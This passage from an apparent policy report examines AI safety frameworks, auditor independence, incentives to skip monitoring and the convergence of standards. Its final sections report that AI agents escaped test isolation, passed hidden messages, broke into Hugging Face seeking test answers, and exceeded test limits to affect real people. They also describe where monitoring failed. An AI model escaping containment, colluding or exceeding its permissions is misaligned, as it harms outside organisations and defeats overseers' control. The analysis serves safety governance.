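SAFA reportedly plans to certify auditors, which would mainly help ensure that they are skilled. A good examination could stop a company from hiring someone who can read a signed review but can't test a monitor. It would do little to make auditors independent, especially if the companies that run SAFA also decide who passes. A strict examination can also leave too few auditors, as happened with Britain's c:cure scheme.

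A public inspector would review the auditors' work after they finished. Its staff, bound to secrecy, could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted and say publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions. Inspectors can push auditors into pointless testing, as they did under section 404, but in AI the more urgent danger is that nobody checks the files. An inspector would need legal powers, because a company could otherwise refuse to open the files.

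Pooled payment deals with the conflict over fees. If each of the accord's six companies paid $5 million into a fund, an independent body could use the $30 million to assign and pay the auditors, and Birch could no longer dismiss one for being too strict. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

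The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show the effect of the pooled payment alone. Random assignment would also be harder with only a handful of qualified auditors. The experiment is still the best evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report.

Government testing makes the most sense for weapons, where the testers may need classified knowledge that a private auditor should not have. Relying on it for everything would be risky, because one policy change could affect every company's tests.

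Pooled payment and a public inspector would probably do the most for auditors' independence, but both are unlikely to exist by 31 December. The six companies could adopt simpler protections in their first contracts by giving up any veto over the auditor's conclusions, letting the auditor announce every important redaction, and agreeing that neither side may end the audit without saying so publicly.

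## What could stop the frameworks converging, or leave the agreement without effect

Even auditors with good contracts need a common text to test companies against. The effort to write one could *stall*, leaving each company with its own rules. This could happen because of rivalry, slow revision, conflicting laws, developers outside the agreements, or suspicion of the largest companies' influence over the drafting. The effort could also end in *distortion*, where companies follow a common text without becoming much safer. Distortion is probably the greater danger, because companies have more reasons to publish similar documents than to change how they work.

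### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all acknowledge in their policies that one company's safeguards achieve less if its rivals have none. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anterola and colleagues collected the passages from all three companies.

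These passages have different consequences. Google DeepMind's sentence is a warning about results and doesn't by itself permit the company to do less. Anthropic has less need of such permission, since its 2026 policy firmly commits it only to what it plans to do whatever its rivals do. OpenAI has an explicit clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it must then meet three conditions:

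- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than it first looks. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and two companies with this clause, Alder and Birch, scored 8 and 5. Alder could drop to 6, but Birch could not then drop to 4, because Alder would still be more careful. Companies that kept to the clause would settle just above the least careful developer, which might have no such clause, rather than lower their safeguards to zero in response to each other.

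But nobody has a score like that. Alder guards its weights mainly against its own staff, while Birch guards its weights mainly against outside hackers. Each could sincerely believe it was the more protective company and then relax.

Under OpenAI's framework, safety advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

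These clauses can also be read more hopefully. A company that would weaken its controls if its rivals did has a reason to maintain them if it can see that its rivals are maintaining theirs. Anterola and colleagues make a similar argument for common minimum thresholds, which they say would ease the pressure to match a weaker rival because outsiders could check every company against the same standard.

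### What verification changes

Monitoring turned a ten-month project at Alder or Birch into a twelve-month one. To see how tempting it might be to skip monitoring, suppose each company would earn $100 million a year from its project if neither had a lead and nothing went wrong. Monitoring costs $20 million. If only one company skips it, that company will finish first and take $30 million of its rival's business. Skipping also makes an accident more likely, and an accident at either company would damage public trust in both. Each company that skips therefore costs both companies an expected $25 million apiece.

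The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars, with Alder's first.

| | Birch monitors | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder monitors** | 80, 80 | 25, 105 |
| **Alder skips** | 105, 25 | 50, 50 |

Alder earns $25 million more by skipping, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both therefore skip and earn $50 million each, when they could have earned $80 million each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise that nobody checks does not change the payoffs in the table.

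Now suppose an outside auditor has a 50 percent chance of catching a company that skips, and getting caught costs $60 million in fines and lost customers. The expected penalty for skipping is then $30 million.

| | Birch monitors | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder monitors** | 80, 80 | 25, 75 |
| **Alder skips** | 75, 25 | 20, 20 |

Each company now does better by monitoring, whatever the other does. The expected penalty only has to exceed the $25 million a company would gain by skipping monitoring. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small unless the state could prove dozens of violations. The European maximum for a company with $10 billion of revenue is $300 million, which would be enough if the chance of getting caught were greater than one in twelve.

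Publicity might deter cheating even without a fine. If an auditor exposed Birch within a month and Alder then dropped its own monitoring, Birch would have one month of high profits and eleven of low profits. It would earn about $55 million over the year, well below the $80 million it could have earned. With good verification, a clause like OpenAI's could therefore help maintain standards, because rivals would know that any advantage from carelessness would be brief.

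The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. A company that expected the first developer of much more powerful AI to dominate the market would care little about the eleven poor months. But the table may understate what an accident costs the company that causes it. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, led to a pause in OpenAI's training and a class action against the company. If lawsuits and delays added more than $25 million to the careless company's expected loss, skipping would not pay even without an auditor.

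### Ten models for every new standard

Even if the companies agree on a text, it may not keep up with new models. The SEC approved the auditing standard AS2 in June 2004 and its replacement, AS5, in July 2007. If a major AI model comes out about every 110 days, developers would release roughly ten in that time. The PCAOB first tried to correct AS2 with a policy statement in May 2005, 11 months after the standard was approved. Developers would release about three models in that time.

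A single company's framework can also fall behind its models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that none of its models had Critical abilities and that it expected to update its framework before any did. Almost 16 months later, it could not rule out that Astra had them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still preparing the new version that month and considered its original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

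Slow revision may do more to distort a standard than to prevent one. If the companies agreed on a test in 2027 and every new model passed it by 2028, their models could go on passing it for years before anyone revised it.

OpenAI changed its working rules within about a month of discovering the break-in, much faster than it changes its framework. A shared text could allow similarly quick changes by separating objectives from numbers. For example, "Monitor every run in which a capable model can use tools" might stay the same for years, while a small technical group redefined "capable" every quarter. A requirement to keep a register of every copy of the weights would hardly need revising.

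### Developers who have signed neither

All six signatories of the White House accord are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and none of the twelve frameworks that METR compared came from a Chinese company.

China has its own versions. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a national industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which no model should cross. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation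 and loss of control. A national standards committee also covered loss of control in its own framework that September.

A reader of the American frameworks would recognise most of this. Chinese institutions seem to be at a similar stage, where they broadly agree on the dangers and the procedure but have no shared controls that an outsider could test. A common vocabulary is therefore possible in principle, but verification would be much harder. A Chinese developer would be reluctant to open its systems to an American auditor, and an American developer would be at least as reluctant to admit a Chinese one.

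This matters most for controls that slow a company down. Alder's managers could argue that monitoring would only let a laboratory in Beijing take the lead. The argument is weaker for other controls. Alder gains from protecting its weights whether or not its Chinese rivals protect theirs, and the more it worries about those rivals, the more it should want strong security.

Open-weight models cause a different problem, whichever country they come from. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues found that these models were less than a year behind the leading closed models and that the gap had narrowed. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed this by retraining the models on fewer than 100 examples. The effect seems to last longer when developers remove dangerous material from the data before training.

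If Birch filters requests to its closed model and an equally capable open model appears nine months later, the filter has mainly delayed misuse by nine months. That delay can still be very useful, because software makers could use Birch's model to find and fix flaws in their products before criminals get a model that good. Open models also don't weaken a company's controls over its own agents or unreleased weights. They limit how much an agreement among closed developers can reduce misuse, but they are not a reason for those developers to postpone agreeing.

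### Why companies grow alike

Companies may well end up with a common text for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field similar. Coercion comes from governments and others that an organisation depends on. Imitation happens when managers are unsure what to do and copy an organisation that seems successful. Professional norms spread through people who have the same training and move between employers. All three can spread a practice that doesn't improve results.

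There are signs of at least two of these pressures in AI. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its framework that its separate reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy helped to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Coercion is visible in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. OpenAI kept the older framework as the foundation for its own decisions.

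Copying can spread good practices as well as empty ones. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how the empty ones survive. They argued that organisations adopt formal rules because outsiders regard them as proper. Following those rules to the letter would often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the rules separate from what they do day to day, and everyone avoids looking too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another kind, in which people follow the rule but it doesn't produce the intended result.

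Both kinds of decoupling could happen at Birch. Its engineers might share a password during a busy month so that one person could give both approvals for an export of weights, in which case the rule would no longer describe how they work. Or two people might conscientiously approve every export while a researcher carried a copy home on a laptop, so that staff followed the approval rule but the weights still got out.

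An auditor ought to catch both, but the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can turn into a ritual that mainly reassures people. Auditors tend to check an organisation's system of checks instead of the work itself, and organisations rearrange their work to leave the kind of records auditors like. When something goes wrong anyway, people call for more audits.

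| Idea | What it predicts for AI companies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| DiMaggio and Powell: organisations grow alike under outside pressure | Frameworks come to share headings and vocabulary, whether or not the controls work | Companies adopt controls after tests show that they work, and drop popular ones that fail |
| Meyer and Rowan: formal rules stay apart from daily work | Staff bypass a safeguard when it threatens a deadline | Staff follow the rule when it is costly and nobody outside is watching |
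| Power: auditing becomes a ritual | Auditors approve signed forms, and each failure brings more auditing | Auditors test the safeguard itself, report failures, and companies change their work |

The first prediction has held up well so far, since the frameworks share a procedure but few specific controls. Power's prediction also has some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, six companies had promised to hire auditors by the end of September. But the METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors was testing the safeguard itself, so that work was more than a ritual. The evidence from accounting is also mixed. AS2 led to a lot of pointless testing, but it also led companies to repair hundreds of real faults.

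### What became of the 2023 promises

The accord's predecessor, the White House commitments, gives some idea of how well companies keep voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence on each item that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

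The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.

Companies scored highest on the commitment to watermark or otherwise identify AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent. Half of them received the points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images, and the other half averaged 84 percent. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, which does not match its scores for individual companies.) Eleven companies scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the accord. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect threats from insiders.

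All 16 companies described what their models could do, which customers would have wanted anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

Meyer and Rowan would have expected this pattern of good results where a promise suited the business and poor ones where keeping it was burdensome or hard for outsiders to see. But the study measured what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security could have scored zero because it kept quiet about it. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and secrecy about security is often sensible. Some of the companies that scored zero also build few models of their own. The study didn't compare companies' behaviour before and after they signed, so it can't show whether the promises changed anything.

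The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Shared norms within the forum may have helped, or the commitments may have suited members better because they build more of the advanced models.

More encouragingly, at least one company had published evidence for each of the three items on weight security, so some disclosure is possible without showing thieves how to steal the weights. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and allow the public to check them. The published text of the accord does little of this, though the companies could still do it in their roadmaps.

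### What failed in the 2026 tests

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than any score because they show controls failing in use. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. In each case, the testers had reduced or removed the safeguards that protect the public, to see what the models could do.

The most serious incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. Agents running an unreleased research model were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. They found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and some then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. An OpenAI team had noticed messages between agents and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in early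 July did not know what those signs meant, and the tests resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alarms did not expose them until 19 July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four smaller cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. One of the incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August.

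In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had intentionally left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The companies' frameworks had acknowledged the danger. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that a model able to get past its isolation and monitoring could undermine its efforts to manage every other risk. But its rule on safeguards against a misbehaving model applied to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold that would trigger specific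 protections.

The table shows which shared control might have helped in each case.

| Incident | What failed | A simple check | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents got around the isolation through unknown flaws, and staff did not act on early signs | Confirm before each run that the internet is out of reach | Probably not, since the isolation had passed its tests |
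| Anthropic's outside partner | The connection was live by mistake | The same check | Almost certainly |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model exceeded its permission on an open connection | Restrict the model to an approved list of outside systems | Probably, if the restriction held |

Live monitoring of every test in which a capable model can use tools might have caught all of these incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic's experience also suggests that the behaviour leaves visible traces. When it scanned some 481 million records of its models' work, it found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Its first search had missed one of the four because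 it overlooked a set of records, and a live monitor would likewise miss incidents in any tests it didn't cover.

An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. In May, OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem without a new monitor. A shared control would need to specify who must respond, how soon, and who can stop the test.

These failures fit Bromley and Powell's version of decoupling better than Meyer and Rowan's. OpenAI put real work and resources into monitoring, but did not monitor where the danger was. An auditor who checked only whether the existing monitors operated as intended could have given OpenAI a clean report in June. Other evidence is closer to Meyer and Rowan's version. Duball relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. According to that report, executives wanted faster testing,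 which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

Better isolation would not be enough. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later traced the cause to models resorting to forbidden methods on hard tasks. None of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed. Rewarding a model for reporting that it is stuck might therefore prevent some of this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise cites as causes both a security failure and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that independent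 researchers also doubt that stronger security alone will prevent similar incidents.

Any shared controls would have to cover more than the six signatories, because an outside partner and a government institute ran the tests in which Claude escaped. The simplest solution is for companies to give their strongest models only to testers who accept the same controls.

All this gives some reason for optimism about distortion. An empty control can survive for years if nothing tests it, but these failures were public, expensive and specific. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The UK institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies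 to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. A shared log could eventually show which AI controls had failed, as corrected accounts did for financial controls.

How independent those investigations are will depend partly on who sets their limits. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to its premises for six days, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning signs OpenAI's staff saw in May fell outside those dates, so the public knows about them mainly because OpenAI chose to include them in its own report.
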